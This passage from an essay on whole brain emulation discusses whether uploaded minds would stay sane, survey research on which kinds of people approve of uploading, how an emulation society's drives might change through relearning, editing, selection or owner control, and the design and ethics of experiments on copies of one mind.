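All of these predictions assume that emulations could function, which Dourado doubts in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*. Human minds evolved for Paleolithic life and, in Dourado's view, already cope badly with desks, candy and indoor light. Dourado cites an estimate that 15% of people in developed countries are severely depressed. Losing the body would be a much larger change than moving indoors. Designers might simulate sunlight and exercise, but they could miss thousands of other influences, so Dourado expects emulations to go insane whatever anyone does.

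Hanson partly agrees. In his 1994 essay, he says that an upload would probably go mad or attempt suicide if it had no connection to the world, or if the model got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong. He thinks even crude fingers and eyes or ears could be enough to make life worth living. Dourado is right that designers cannot list everything a brain needs from a body. But people paralyzed from the neck down lose much bodily sensation and usually stay sane, which suggests that a mind can do without some of it. They still have hormones and a beating heart, however, so their experience is weak evidence about a mind with no body at all.

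Dourado's argument also matters for selection. If 99 of the first 100 emulations broke down, a company could make a million copies of the one that did not. The society would then descend from someone with an unusually low need for a body, whose disgust, pain and fear might be unusual too. The other 99 would have suffered in the search for that person, and Dourado doubts that anyone would be allowed to keep trying.

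### Who would volunteer first

The first emulations might differ from the rest of humanity before anyone edited or selected them, because some people would be more willing than others to undergo the procedure. The evidence about who they would be is indirect. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, asked 952 people in the United States and Finland to judge a fictional scientist. In the original version of the story, he injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy them to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

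In two of the Finnish studies, people who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, such as overhearing strangers have sex, condemned the scientist more. Disgust at sources of infection, such as dog mess, made no clear difference, so the objection to uploading does not seem to be a fear of germs. The destination of the scientist's mind, whether a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, also made no significant difference.

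In a single study of 221 people, those who were more anxious about death tended to approve of the scientist more, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included sexual disgust.

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) found the link with sexual disgust again in a survey of 1,007 English-speaking adults, reported in *The dark path to eternal life*. Approval of uploading was also higher among people who accepted sacrificing one person to save several, and among those who scored high on Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative outlook. The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy instead, but it was weak and depended on the statistical model. The Machiavellianism result came from an unplanned analysis.

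Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, analyzed further answers from the same people. Those who did not believe in an afterlife gave the scientist an average approval of 4.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for those who did. People who felt strongly that their life mattered approved less.

The table shows estimates of what these correlations could mean for the first emulations, assuming that the traits follow bell curves and that the volunteers come from the 10% of people who most approve of uploading.

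| Trait | Correlation with approval | Volunteers compared with the average person |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | 0.56 standard deviations lower |
| Disgust at sources of infection | −0.08 | 0.14 lower |
| Willingness to sacrifice one to save several | 0.26 | 0.46 higher |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 | 0.32 higher |
| Feeling that one's life matters | −0.19 | 0.33 lower |

These differences are modest and may be overestimates, because participants judged someone else's actions in a story, and people can approve of something without wanting to do it themselves. Still, the volunteers would probably be about as squeamish about germs as everyone else, though their sexual morality might be more relaxed.

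If people who fear death are keener to upload, the first emulations might be more afraid of it than the average person, but competition among employers could then favor those that accept deletion. Some people would also have no choice about being scanned. Oesterheld notes that it might become attractive to scan children, who could adapt more easily. This could give an advantage to ruthless countries and to psychopathic parents' children, who are more likely to be psychopathic themselves. Some emulations might therefore be unusually callous.

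### Four routes of change

After the first scans, a society's drives could change in four ways.

| Route | What happens | Likely speed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow relearning | Safe experience weakens a learned fear | Months to centuries | Mostly the emulation |
| Deliberate editing | An engineer changes a circuit at the emulation's request | Minutes | The emulation |
| Selection among copies | Some minds make more copies than others | Years | Employers and the emulations that agree to copies |
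| Change imposed by an owner | Whoever controls the hardware alters the mind | Minutes | The owner |

Selection can change the average strength of a drive in a society without changing it in any individual. Suppose the two members of a society rate their fear of deletion at 8 and 2 out of 10, for an average of 5. If the calmer one makes nine copies of itself and the other makes none, the average falls to about 2.5, although nobody has become less afraid. A researcher who surveyed that society could easily conclude, wrongly, that emulations get used to the idea of deletion.

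Relearning depends on keeping new memories. An employer might start a worker every day from the same backup, because that version is rested and well trained. A worker with a fear of dogs would then still have that fear at full strength each morning, however many friendly dogs it had met the day before.

An owner might also want to keep drives that the emulation would rather lose. A worker that fears deletion is easier to threaten, and one that cannot wait for a reward may accept a worse contract. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish between changes that are good for the individual and those that are good for society. Greater compassion, for instance, might have harmed an ancestor who spared an enemy, yet still be good for everyone else. An owner's profit is a third standard. A change that made an emulation more obedient could pass the challenge from the owner's point of view and be terrible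 for the emulation.

An owner could also combine the routes by editing one worker and then copying only the edited version. Any mistake or cruelty in the edit would spread to every copy.

### Comparing copies of one mind

Emulation would let researchers test directly what a drive does. They could start two copies from the same backup, weaken disgust in one, put both in identical surroundings and ask them to judge the same acts. The copies would have the same childhood, politics and temperament, so none of these could explain a difference in their answers. Such explanations are harder to rule out in existing human studies, because people who are easily disgusted differ from others in many ways, and the women in South Africa with amygdala damage have lived with their illness since childhood.

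One pair would not be enough, because the same person can answer differently on two occasions. The researchers would need many copies of each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations with different people in each group, they need about:

*people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²*

Researchers would need about 1,300 people per group to detect the effect of passing disgust on moral judgment, which Landy and Goodwin put at 0.11 standard deviations. If 95% of the variation in people's answers comes from lasting differences between them, copies of one person would show only the remaining 5%, and about 65 copies per group would be enough. But researchers would learn only how disgust affects that person, and they would have to scan many people to learn how it affects humans in general.

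They could also separate the effects of real danger, belief in danger and the fear circuit, which are mixed together in human cases. Half the copies would live in a dangerous world and half in a safe one. Within each world, half would believe they were in danger, and half of each resulting group would have the fear circuit. With 65 copies in each of the eight combinations, the experiment would need 520. Running the copies faster could fit a century of safety into a few months, although such a long wait could itself affect their impatience.

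Switching a drive off would still be a crude test, since its circuit may have several functions. Weakening the drive in small steps, and testing memory and attention as well as moral judgment, would help show which function was responsible for the result.

The experiment could be deeply unethical. If emulations can feel, it would create 520 people, deceive half of them about their safety and expose half to real danger. Deleting them afterward might be killing them, and pausing them indefinitely might not be much better. Keeping them all running would be kinder, but someone would have to pay for it.

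The original person could consent beforehand, and every copy would remember agreeing. But a copy that woke up in danger might want to withdraw, and the researchers could not let it do so without losing part of the experiment. They might avoid the problem by recruiting people who did not mind what happened to their copies, but those people would be poor subjects for a study of the fear of death.
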